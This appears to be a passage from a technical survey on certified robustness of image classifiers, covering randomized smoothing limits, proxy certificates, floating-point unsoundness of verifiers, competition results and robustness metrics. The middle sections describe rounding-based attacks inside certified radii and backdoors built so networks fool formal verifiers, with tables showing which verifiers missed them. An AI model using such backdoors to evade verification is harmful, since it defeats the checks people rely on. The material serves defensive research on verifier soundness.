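The ℓ2 radius does not depend on the number of input values, d, but the ℓ∞ radius that follows from it is smaller by a factor of √d. With σ = 0.5 and unanimous votes, the ℓ2 cap of 1.906 gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.034 on CIFAR-10, or 8.8 colour levels. On an ImageNet photograph, which has 150,528 values, it gives 0.0049, or 1.3 levels. Certifying 8 levels on ImageNet would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2, which with 100,000 samples requires σ to be at least 3.2. Pixel values range only from 0 to 1, so noise of that size would hide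 almost everything in the photograph.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) covers a broad class of distributions that add independent noise to each input value. It proves that for p above 2, the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks with the input dimension d at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1/√d for ℓ∞. Normal noise already achieves this rate, so switching to another distribution in the class would not improve it. Within its own family of distributions, normal noise is the best choice up to a constant factor.

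Noise that looks better suited to ℓ∞ can be much worse. Lee and colleagues derived the exact ℓ∞ radius for uniform noise between −γ and γ:

2γ − 2γ(1.5 − p)^(1/d)

With γ = 1 and p = 0.99, this gives 0.40 for three input values but only 0.0004 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The noise around x and the noise around the attacked input each fill a cube. If the attacker shifts every value by r, the two cubes share a fraction (1 − r/2)ᵈ of their volume, which quickly approaches zero as d grows. If the cubes overlap too little, the votes at x can't guarantee the prediction for the attacked input.

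These results assume a fixed noise level, but Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. They prove this for an image with twice as many pixels along each side. The classifier can average each block of 2 × 2 pixels, which halves the noise, so it can use twice the σ and certify twice the ℓ2 radius. The ℓ∞ radius stays the same because it is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, which also doubles.

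Some papers extend the dimension problem to ℓ2. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes an upper bound on the certified ℓ2 radius, equal to 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise, and concludes that the certified radius shrinks as d grows. For normal noise with a fixed σ, this conclusion does not follow, because the ball's radius is roughly σ√d and the bound is therefore about 5σ in any dimension.

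The ℓ∞ limit applies to certificates that use only the class probabilities under one kind of noise, and G may be more robust than these certificates can prove. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) discusses double sampling, which might avoid this limit by sampling from a second noise distribution to gather more information about F.

### The cost of sampling

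Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, using a single graphics card. At that rate, certifying 10,000 ImageNet images would take almost 13 days.

Using fewer samples reduces accuracy less than one might expect. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives an approximate formula for how the expected radius depends on the number of samples. The formula also applies to models that combine images and text. For example, with σ = 0.5 and 90% of the votes, cutting the samples from 100,000 to 1,000 lowers the certified radius from 0.63 to 0.56. Large radii shrink more, because the maximum certifiable radius falls from 1.91 to 1.23.

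*RRISE* (2026) describes several ways to use samples more efficiently. A program can stop sampling once the radius estimate is stable enough, give ambiguous inputs more samples than easy ones, or reuse results from a related classifier. All these methods still run the network on noisy copies of each new input.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a formula. It approximates the network near the input by a linear model and calculates how noise passes through that model. The paper reports that certification is nearly ten times as fast, and that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0 (the sum of the sizes of all the changes) is 76.1%, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. It describes the results as statistically sound, but a gain this large needs an independent check. A linear model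 can differ from the network it approximates, so the reported radii are certificates for the real system only if the proof accounts for that difference.

Lipschitz-bounded networks need only one run per image and no samples, but they certify fewer ImageNet images. At an ℓ2 radius of about 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues list LipNeXt, a Lipschitz-bounded network with two billion parameters, as certifying 41.2% of images. Smoothing certified 56.08% with the much smaller ResNet-50, but it needed 2,000 runs per image.

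### Guarantees averaged over inputs

The faster test from the section on local certificates, which Zargarbashi and colleagues call a proxy certificate, avoids most of those runs in exchange for a weaker guarantee. Before deployment, they tune it on a few hundred unlabelled images:

1. Run the full smoothing certificate on every image. Only the images it rejects can later count as false approvals.
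2. Add noise to each image once, and record the score that the network gives to the predicted class.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which few enough of the rejected images score above it.

At run time, the system chooses a label by majority vote over 50 noisy copies. It then approves the label if the score on one more noisy copy is above the threshold.

The half-space formula determines how many false approvals step 3 can allow. Suppose the limit is 5%, σ = 0.5 and the attacker's budget is 0.14. If the noisy test wrongly approves at most 2.7% of unattacked images, an attack can raise that share to at most 5%. With 500 tuning images, step 3 can then allow 12 false approvals. At a budget of 0.5, it can allow one. At 0.75, the permitted share is 0.08%, and 500 images are too few to establish a share that low, even with no false approvals.

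The results on ImageNet with ResNet-50 follow this pattern:

| Radius | Correct and certified, full smoothing | Correct and approved, proxy | False approvals measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.08% | 48.53% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 53.61% | 41.70% | 1.25% |
| 0.50 | 47.62% | 28.04% | 0.26% |
| 0.75 | 41.12% | none | – |

A version that needs more computation draws up to 20,000 noisy copies of each image during tuning, which allows larger radii. On the vision transformer pipeline at radius 0.75, it approved 38.9% of images, while full smoothing certified 59.8%. The system can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image. With ResNet-50 at radius 0.14, this approved 72.35% of images, about two percentage points more than full smoothing alone, with an average of 829 runs per image. Some of these approvals may be false.

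The 5% limit is a marginal guarantee, meaning it holds on average over future images, the choice of tuning images and the noise. Suppose 4% of images belong to one rare class, and the proxy approves a changed label on every attacked image of that class but nowhere else. The average is 4%, so the guarantee holds, but an attacker who targets that class always succeeds. This cannot happen under the guarantee of Cohen and colleagues, which limits the chance of a false certificate to 0.1% for each image separately.

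An unlucky set of tuning images can also push the error above the limit. In one run with the vision transformer at radius 0, Zargarbashi and colleagues measured an error of 5.79%. The tuning images must also come from the same distribution as the unaltered images the system will receive, but the method doesn't prevent an attacker from choosing which images to submit. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the proxy for tasks that tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

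## When the proof does not cover the running program

The certificates described so far prove something about a formula over real numbers, which have unlimited precision. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds the result of almost every operation. A claim that a classifier is robust therefore involves three objects:

- **The real-number network** is the mathematical function that most proofs describe.
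- **The verifier** is the program that carries out the proof. It rounds its own calculations and may contain bugs.
- **The deployed network** is the program that labels inputs, on particular hardware and at a particular precision.

A verifier's "robust" answer is reliable for the deployed network only if the verifier is right about the real-number network and the deployed network gives the same labels throughout the ball. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if it is right about the real-number network and practically sound if it is right about the deployed one. They know of no verifier that is practically sound when the deployed network can do its calculations in different orders.

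### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which is scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Class A's score is 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4, and class B's score is 101. A's exact score is 102, so the real-number classifier outputs A.

If the machine adds from left to right, it rounds 100 + 0.4 = 100.4 to 100. The same happens at each later step, so A scores 100 and the output is B. If the machine adds the small numbers first, they sum to 2.0, so A scores 102 and the output is A.

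Real formats keep more digits, about 7 in 32 bits and 16 in 64 bits, but behave the same way. In 64 bits, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The result also depends on the precision, since 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32 bits and 1 in 64 bits.

A unit in a network may add hundreds of products. A graphics processor splits such a sum among many cores, and the order in which it combines the parts can vary from run to run. The order also depends on the software library and the number of images processed together. In an ordinary network, the resulting differences in the scores are usually tiny, so they change the label only when two scores nearly tie. But such ties do occur at the edge of the largest ball in which a classifier is stable.

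### Wrong labels inside the certified radius

Jia and Rinard exploited such near-ties in 2020. They changed the brightness of a test image to make a synthetic one, and then found a wrong label inside the synthetic image's certified ball. Jin and colleagues point out that the wrongly labelled image lay outside the certified ball of the original test image. Their own attack works on unaltered test images:

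1. Find the direction in which the decision boundary is closest.
2. Move the image in that direction by the certified radius.
3. Try many neighbouring points, shifting each coordinate by at most two of the smallest steps the number format allows.
4. Look for a point with a different label whose distance from the original does not exceed the radius.

The computed distance is also rounded, so they used two standards. The weak standard requires the distance computed by ordinary software to be no greater than the radius, while the strong one requires this of a guaranteed upper bound on the true distance.

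On random linear classifiers, for which the radius formula is exact, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time under the weak standard and 5% under the strong one. Rounding makes the radius too large about half the time, which explains the 50%. On 45 linear classifiers, one trained for each pair of MNIST digits, the attack succeeded on up to 23.24% of images under the weak standard and up to 0.16% under the strong one. In one case, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925, and a change of length 333.6087764918924 changed the predicted digit from 1 to 0.

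For neural networks, Jin and colleagues found an adversarial example and then tested whether a verifier would certify a ball whose radius was the computed distance to that example. A sound verifier should never certify such a ball.

| Verifier | Network | Adversarial examples found | Balls wrongly certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 1 hidden unit, digits 0 and 1 | 2,078 | 53 (2.6%) |
| Mixed-integer solver | 100 hidden units, ordinary training | 9,671 | 1,531 (15.8%) |
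| Mixed-integer solver | 100 hidden units, positive weights only | 8,406 | 5,108 (60.8%) |

These tests used only the weak standard, and the search approached the boundary in steps of 0.00001. The failures therefore occurred at budgets extremely close to the true radius. Someone certifying at a round number such as 0.1 would rarely pick such a budget by chance. A method that reports the largest radius it can prove is at greater risk because it may return a value right at the boundary.

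Jin and colleagues also report attack success rates of up to 21.11% against randomised smoothing, but rounding probably explains little of this. The highest rate came from using 100 noisy copies per prediction, and it fell to 4.79% with 10,000 copies. More copies reduce sampling error but not rounding error. The attack also tried 1,000 points per image and counted a single changed vote as a success, so a few unlucky samples near a tie would have been enough for the attack to succeed. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their results relate to the failure probability of randomised smoothing.

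### Safety gaps and outward rounding

One possible repair is to subtract a small safety gap from every radius. This takes almost no extra computation, but Jin and colleagues show that no fixed gap is always large enough. For a linear classifier with weights of 3.3 × 10⁻⁹, and input values and a constant of 3.3 × 10⁹, the rounding error in the radius can be on the order of 1,000.

The radius in this example is above 10¹⁶, so the error is less than one part in a trillion of it, and a gap proportional to the radius would cover it. But a proportional gap fails when large numbers cancel. For example, computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right in double precision gives 0 instead of 1, because the first sum is rounded to 2⁵³.

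Outward rounding tracks the error instead of guessing it. The program replaces every number with an interval, and after each operation it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. On the three-digit machine, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. The interval always contains the true value, so the lower end of the final interval is a sound radius for the real-number classifier. When Jin and colleagues applied this to the random linear classifiers, their attack's success rate fell to 0% under both standards. They left its use in neural network verifiers to future work, although some verifiers already round outward.

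Outward rounding requires extra computation and gives looser bounds. Adding A's score from left to right with outward rounding gives an interval from 100 to 105, which contains the true value of 102 but is too wide to prove that A's score exceeds 101. Hardware can also be an obstacle. PyRAT came third in the 2026 verification competition described by Ladner and colleagues. Its developers claim floating-point soundness on ordinary processors, but not on the graphics processors it can use for large networks.

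### Networks that behave differently once deployed

Outward rounding accounts for the verifier's rounding but not for the deployed network's. If the verifier adds the small numbers in A's score first, every step is exact and the interval contains only 102. The verifier can then prove that A's score is higher than B's score of 101. A deployed program that adds from left to right still computes 100 for A and outputs B.

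Szász and colleagues prove that, in every standard floating-point format, if the deployed program may add numbers in any order, the verifier's interval misses a value the program can produce for some inputs and some orders. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest before adding them does not always give the lowest possible result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

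An attacker who supplies the network can turn this gap into a backdoor, a hidden way to make the network misbehave. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues added units to a network to exploit numerical errors in the verifier's optimisation solver. Szász and colleagues inserted units in the same way, but theirs respond to differences between the verifier and the deployed program. The simplest computes ω + 1 − ω. With ω = 2²⁴, the result is 0 in 32-bit floating point and 1 in 64-bit, and this number determines whether the network gives correct or wrong labels.

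Three more backdoors, Order1, Order2 and Order3, depend on the order of addition. Order3, the hardest to detect, adds 512 ones, then ω = 2⁵³, then −ω. In that order nothing needs rounding and the result is 512. If ω comes first, each added 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0, which activates the wrong labels. A verifier that follows the written order gets an interval containing only 512, even with outward rounding. Order1 is the easiest to detect because outward rounding in the written order already gives an interval that includes the harmful value.

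Szász and colleagues put the backdoors into an MNIST network with 98.11% accuracy, which fell to 0.11% whenever a backdoor was active. They ran the three order-dependent versions in eight environments, which varied the software library (PyTorch or Flux), the processor (ordinary or graphics) and the number of images processed at a time (one or ten). Order1 was active in five of the eight. On PyTorch with a graphics processor, the Order1 network misclassified almost every digit when it received one image at a time, but almost none when it received ten. Order2 was active only on Flux with a graphics processor and single images, and Order3 was active in none of the eight environments.

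They then ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test images. "Found" means that the verifier certified none of the images, as it should.

| Verifier | Precision backdoor | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 | Zombori's backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | missed | found | missed | missed | missed |
| MN-BaB | missed | found | missed | missed | missed |
| β-CROWN | missed | found | missed | missed | found |
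| GCP-CROWN | missed | found | missed | missed | found |
| DeepPoly | missed | found | found | missed | found |
| RefinePoly | missed | found | found | missed | missed |
| DeepZ | missed | found | found | missed | found |
| RefineZono | missed | found | found | missed | solver error |

β-CROWN ran in three settings: 32 bits on an ordinary processor, and 64 bits on both kinds of processor. The results were the same in all three, except that Zombori's backdoor had no 32-bit version to test. The precision backdoor was always set to become active at a precision the verifier was not using.

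The failures on the precision backdoor and Order2 are the most serious, because real environments activated both backdoors. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on Order2 to wider intervals or a lucky order of calculation. The Order3 result is weaker evidence of practical danger because no tested environment activated that backdoor. Szász and colleagues still argue that verifiers should detect it, since it is very hard to list every order a complex system might use.

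These backdoors matter most to someone who certifies a network that a stranger built. In a network trained in good faith, disagreements should mostly occur at near-ties. They can still cause errors. Szász and colleagues cite work by Shanmugavelu and colleagues in which changing the order of operations was enough to create adversarial inputs.

One remedy is to make the deployed program add numbers in a fixed order. Interval bounds are then practically sound if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. However, the program loses some of the speed of parallel hardware, and a change of library or batch size can invalidate the proof. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed unit. Addition is then exact in any order unless a number exceeds the permitted range. The network needs coarser weights, but the resulting errors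 have a known limit.

The discretization certificate for MNIST partly avoids the problem because it runs the base model on every image that can reach it. If the deployed program runs the base model in the same way and always gives the same image the same label, the check already accounts for the base model's rounding.

### Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

A verifier can also be wrong because of a programming mistake. Such mistakes are hard to notice on standard test problems because nobody knows the correct answers to the difficult ones. If a verifier returns "robust" and no attack finds a counterexample, the result may be correct, or the attacks may have missed a counterexample.

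SoundnessBench, a set of test problems from the α,β-CROWN team, addresses this by planting counterexamples in some of its problems. These counterexamples are designed to be hard for attacks such as PGD to find. A verifier that returns "robust" on a problem with a planted counterexample is certainly wrong.

A second set, SAT ReLU, is built from logical formulas whose variables are either true or false. Its designer generates 50 formulas that can be made true by some choice of values and 50 that cannot, then translates each into a small ReLU network. A network has a counterexample exactly when its formula can be made true, so the correct answer is known for all 100 networks.

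Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, construct problems where the correct answer is "robust". One construction begins with the function

t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β)

Between α and β both ReLU terms are zero, so the function equals the constant t. For an input of 0.5 and a budget of 0.1, setting α = 0.4 and β = 0.6 makes the function constant on the whole ball. The designer can then attach a network of any size, whose output cannot change inside the ball. Another construction uses ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) with b greater than c. This difference is never negative, but a verifier that bounds the two terms separately may fail to prove it.

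Five verifiers ran on 225 generated robust problems, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. α,β-CROWN solved 193, the most of the five. The others solved between 105 and 188, partly because some do not support every type of network in the set.

Several verifiers also returned "not robust" on problems that were robust. Many of these errors came from numerical tolerances, for example when the budget was 99.9% of the exact robust radius. These errors reject safe inputs but don't certify anything false. A mixed-integer solver computes the exact radius in these problems, and it also rounds, so the labels are more subject to numerical error than those of the two algebraic constructions.

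Troxell and colleagues found a more serious error when they set the budget above the exact radius. A popular verifier returned "robust" on problems where the classifier was not robust. A bug in how it handled "or" conditions caused the error. These conditions are common in this field because, with many classes, a counterexample is any point where at least one wrong class scores higher than the correct one. The developers have since fixed the bug.

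### Wrong answers at VNN-COMP 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs many verifiers on the same problems each year. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150 points, and "unknown" or a timeout scores zero, so a tool gains on average from guessing only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right. When tools disagree, the one that claims a counterexample has to produce it.

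Rounding also complicates checking whether a counterexample is valid. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the problem's conditions by up to a small tolerance. The three-pixel image from the earlier sections has a robust radius of 0.0075, so the classifier is robust there at a budget of 0.00745. With an input tolerance of 0.0001, a point at distance 0.00755 would still have counted as a counterexample, so "robust" and "not robust" could both have been marked correct.

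In 2026 the input in a counterexample had to meet the original conditions exactly. The organisers ran each input through one fixed version of the network software and checked the scores. If the scores missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the organisers could not use its counterexample to penalise a tool that had given the opposite answer. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference software also rounds, so a borderline case may give a different result on another system.

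Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the main track. The counts combine wrong answers with claimed counterexamples that were missing or invalid.

| Tool | Penalties | Where most occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | sentence classification (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | sentence classification (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | sentence classification (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU (14) |
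| ACT | 10 | distribution shift (7) |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generation (2) |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

A late bug in the code that writes out Agate's counterexamples made them invalid, so its total is a poor measure of its proofs. On the 60 SoundnessBench problems, NeuralSAT gave 27 correct answers and received eight penalties, for a score of −930. α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers, but one penalty reduced its score to 440. Vibecheck solved only 53 problems but received no penalties, and it won the benchmark with 530. It came second overall, also without penalties. Its developers built it in two months, largely with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

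The competition can mark an answer correct even when the tool has not proved it. SobolBox reports that a property holds when its samples and searches find no violation, and its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition counted 204 of these answers as correct and gave SobolBox only two penalties.

The benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network, shows the same weakness. ACT answered that the property held in all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN did so for only 123. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Its answers may all be right, but the benchmark's designers had already removed problems on which a strong PGD attack succeeded, and they warn that the remaining problems may not reveal unsound verifiers.

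### Checking the proof instead of trusting the program

Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal that would close this gap, which is to require verifiers to submit a proof whenever they claim that a property holds. A separate program would then check the proof. For the network with two ReLU units in the section on weights, the branch-and-bound proof at a budget of 0.4 had three cases, each with a positive bound. A checker would recompute the bounds and confirm that the three cases cover the whole ball. It wouldn't have to search for a good way to split the problem, so it could be much smaller and simpler than the verifier.

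The checker can also avoid rounding by doing the additions and multiplications exactly, since every floating-point weight is a fraction. This is slow, because the fractions grow longer from layer to layer and the proof may have many cases. A fast verifier that works in 32 bits might submit a bound that is slightly too tight and fails the exact check. Even a successful check covers only the real-number network, unless the proof also accounts for the deployed program's arithmetic.

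A formally verified certifier has a machine-checked proof that its code never returns "robust" wrongly. Its developers prove this once for the program instead of once for every input. This is easiest for a simple method, such as a Lipschitz certificate with a known constant. A branch-and-bound verifier that uses GPU code and an external solver is far harder to verify, and each change to the code may require a new proof.

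The proof about the code must also describe the computer's actual arithmetic. If it treats the program's numbers as real numbers, the attack of Jin and colleagues remains possible. A proof over the real numbers would still catch some mathematical errors, such as the strict inequality that made the published discretization certificate unsound at a tie.

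## Robustness accuracy and the bounds on it

The predicate R concerns one labelled input. To describe a whole classifier, Chen and colleagues use the probability that R is true for an input drawn from the data distribution D, which they call robustness accuracy:

Pr₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [R(x, y)] = Pr₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [F(T(z)) = y for any ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε]

The condition on z is inside the probability, so the attacker may choose a different change for every input. Robustness accuracy is therefore the accuracy under the strongest possible attack.

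When ε = 0, the ball contains only x, and R reduces to F(x) = y. Robustness accuracy then equals ordinary accuracy, also called clean accuracy. As ε grows, R can change from true to false at an input but never back, so robustness accuracy never rises. Clean accuracy is therefore an upper bound on robustness accuracy for every ε.

### Wrong inputs and unstable inputs

R fails at an input either because the classifier is wrong there already, or because it is right but some change within the budget alters its output:

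1 − robustness accuracy = Pr[F(x) ≠ y] + Pr[F(x) = y, but F is unstable on the ball]

Suppose a classifier F has these results on ten inputs:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Robust radius | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

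At a budget of 0.1, inputs 9 and 10 fail because F misclassifies them, and inputs 1 and 2 fail because F is unstable there. R is true at the other six, so robustness accuracy is 60%. The output is stable on 70% of the inputs, because F also gives the same label, though a wrong one, throughout the ball around input 10. The figure reported in a paper will therefore be higher if it is the share of unchanged predictions than if it is the share of inputs where R is true.

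### Why certificates and attacks bracket the true figure

Chen and colleagues note that experiments cannot measure robustness accuracy directly. They can bound it from both sides. Take one classifier, one list of labelled inputs and one budget in one norm:

- If a sound certificate succeeds on an input, R is true there, by the definition of a certificate.
- If R is true at an input, its ball contains no counterexample, so no attack can find one and the input survives every attack.

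The certified inputs are therefore a subset of the robust inputs, which are a subset of the inputs that survive attack. Taking shares gives the bracket:

certified accuracy ≤ robustness accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

In the example, suppose a certificate succeeds on inputs 5 to 8, while an attack breaks input 1 but misses the counterexample near input 2. Certified accuracy is then 40% and attack accuracy is 70%, with the true robustness accuracy of 60% between them. The 30-point gap comes from inputs 2, 3 and 4, which neither method has settled.

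The inequality can fail if the two figures cover different inputs. De Palma lists a TinyImageNet network with 32.6% certified accuracy on the first 500 test images and 32.30% accuracy under AutoAttack on all 10,000. On the full set, its certified accuracy is 27.88%.

It can also fail if a certificate is unsound. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues exploited flaws in the published code of GloRo, a Lipschitz certifier. The code certified one network on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58, although an even larger share had adversarial examples within that distance. If certified accuracy is higher than attack accuracy on the same inputs, either a certificate is false or an attack went outside the allowed ball.

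### Reading the gap

The lower and upper bounds on robustness accuracy divide a test set into four groups. The table shows these groups for the networks that Melis and colleagues trained with AD-CERT, their distillation method. All perturbation budgets are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Dataset and budget | Misclassified | Correct, but attack succeeds | Unsettled | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.75% | 0.70% | 0.02% | 98.53% |
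| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% | 4.21% | 0.66% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 20.79% | 10.82% | 3.31% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.31% | 17.00% | 0.85% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 59.94% | 8.92% | 2.95% | 28.19% |

On MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.1, only two of the 10,000 digits remain unsettled. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, robustness accuracy must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%, so a better attack or verifier could move either bound by at most 0.85 percentage points. Most of this network's failures are misclassifications of unperturbed images.

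The adversarially trained teacher of that network, by contrast, misclassifies 26.45% of the images, and AutoAttack finds adversarial examples for another 31.56%. Melis and colleagues tried to verify ten images, allowing 1,000 seconds for each, and proved none robust, so the remaining 41.99% are probably almost all unsettled.

A gap this wide can mean that the certificate is too loose, that the attack is too weak, or both. Only further work on the same network can show which. Stronger attacks can lower the upper bound, as they did for the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence, and a tighter verifier can raise the lower bound, as the mixed-integer solver did for an adversarially trained MNIST network. For the CIFAR-10 teacher, a loose certificate is the more likely cause, because adversarial training has withstood years of attacks, while verifiers are known to perform poorly on the networks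 it produces.

The bounds can also leave a comparison between two classifiers undecided. The teacher's robustness accuracy could be anywhere from almost 0% to 41.99%, which includes every possible value for the student's. The teacher is probably more robust, but nobody has proved it. One classifier is certain to be more robust than another on the same test set only if its certified accuracy exceeds the other's attack accuracy.

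Chen and colleagues define robustness accuracy with R, but in their experiments they use the same name for accuracy under attack. Accuracy measured by running attacks is only an upper bound on robustness accuracy as defined with R.

### Curves, mean radii and adversarial frequency

Robustness accuracy at a single budget says nothing about other budgets. Plotting it against ε gives a curve that starts at clean accuracy and falls as ε grows. A certificate that returns a radius gives a lower bound on the whole curve from one pass through the test set. For a Lipschitz-bounded network in the ℓ2 norm, Brau and colleagues write this lower bound as

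certified accuracy at ε = Pr[M(x, y) > L√2 ε]

where M is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and L is the Lipschitz constant. A verifier that answers yes or no has to run again at each budget.

The mean robust radius summarizes the robustness accuracy curve in one number, the area under it, if misclassified inputs count as zero. Of the ten inputs above, the eight classified correctly have radii that add up to 1.16, so the mean is 0.116. Researchers usually cannot compute robust radii, so they report the average certified radius instead, which is the area under the certified curve.

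Bastani and colleagues proposed a different pair of summaries in 2016. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose robust radius is at most ε. Adversarial severity is the average radius of those inputs, so a lower severity means closer counterexamples. Both depend on whether the output changes, regardless of whether it was correct. At ε = 0.1, only inputs 1, 2 and 9 have a robust radius that small, so F has a frequency of 30% and a severity of about 0.037.

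Severity is only useful alongside the frequency, because it can get worse when a classifier improves. If retraining raised the radius of input 9 from 0.05 to 0.2, the frequency would fall to 20%, but the severity would fall to 0.03, as if the classifier had become more fragile.

Comparing F with a second classifier, H, shows how much the choice of summary matters. H is correct on all ten inputs, with a robust radius of 0.08 on nine of them and 0.98 on the tenth.

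| Summary | F | H | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 100% | H |
| Robustness accuracy at 0.05 | 60% | 100% | H |
| Robustness accuracy at 0.10 | 60% | 10% | F |
| Mean robust radius | 0.116 | 0.170 | H |
| Median robust radius | 0.135 | 0.080 | F |
| Adversarial frequency at 0.10 | 30% | 90% | F |
| Adversarial severity at 0.10 | 0.037 | 0.080 | H |

H has the larger mean radius only because of one easy input. If that input also had a radius of 0.08, the mean for H would fall to 0.08. A user who needs protection at 0.1 should choose F, although H has the higher clean accuracy and the larger mean radius.

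Randomised smoothing makes this problem worse, because its radius σΦ⁻¹(p) grows steeply as the votes approach unanimity. With σ = 0.5, raising p from 0.60 to 0.70 on a hard input adds 0.14 to its radius, while raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds 0.38. A training method can therefore increase the average radius by making the classifier more confident on images it already handles well.

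Even a useless classifier can have a high average certified radius. Suppose a base classifier gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label, and so is right on a tenth of the test images. With σ = 2 and 100,000 noisy copies of each image, each correctly classified image gets a certified radius of 7.62, so the average over the test set is 0.76. By comparison, the results of Cohen and colleagues at σ = 0.5 imply an average of about 0.53 for a network that classifies 66% of the images correctly. Increasing σ would raise the useless classifier's average without limit.

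Some training methods counteract this tendency. According to Brau and colleagues, the loss function of BRONet, a Lipschitz-bounded network, gives less weight to images whose margin is already well above the target. More of the network's capacity can then be used for images that are not yet certified.

Published rankings also change with the budget. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) compare Lipschitz-bounded networks on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ2 budgets. The networks in this table were trained without generated images.

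| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 136 million parameters | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

The largest LipNeXt network has the highest robustness accuracy of the three at a budget of 36/255 and the lowest at 108/255, where the older AOL network leads. Reporting only one of these budgets could therefore make either network look best, depending on the budget.

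### The highest certified accuracies

The next table gives leading results from the 2026 comparisons by Hu et al., Melis et al. and De Palma et al. Rows are comparable only if they have the same dataset, norm and budget.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 72/255 | LipNeXt with generated images | 92.7% | 68.6% |
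| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | LipNeXt with generated images | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | LipNeXt, trained for this budget | 41.0% | 22.4% |
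| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | ℓ∞, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.17% | 13.96% |

At 2/255, AD-CERT's robustness accuracy lies between 65.08% and 68.39%, and CC-Dist's lies between 64.60% and 70.71%. These ranges overlap, so either network could be the more robust one, even though AD-CERT has the higher certified accuracy.

*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) added generated images to its training set and raised its certified accuracy at 8/255 to 41.78%, above SortNet's 40.39%.

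LipNeXt's results come largely from its size. It keeps its weight matrices orthogonal, so multiplying by them preserves lengths, and it shifts values between neighbouring positions in the image instead of using convolutions. Earlier designs needed heavy computation to keep the Lipschitz constant small, while LipNeXt updates the matrices with a short approximation and corrects the accumulated error after each pass through the training data. This allowed Hu and colleagues to train a network with two billion parameters.

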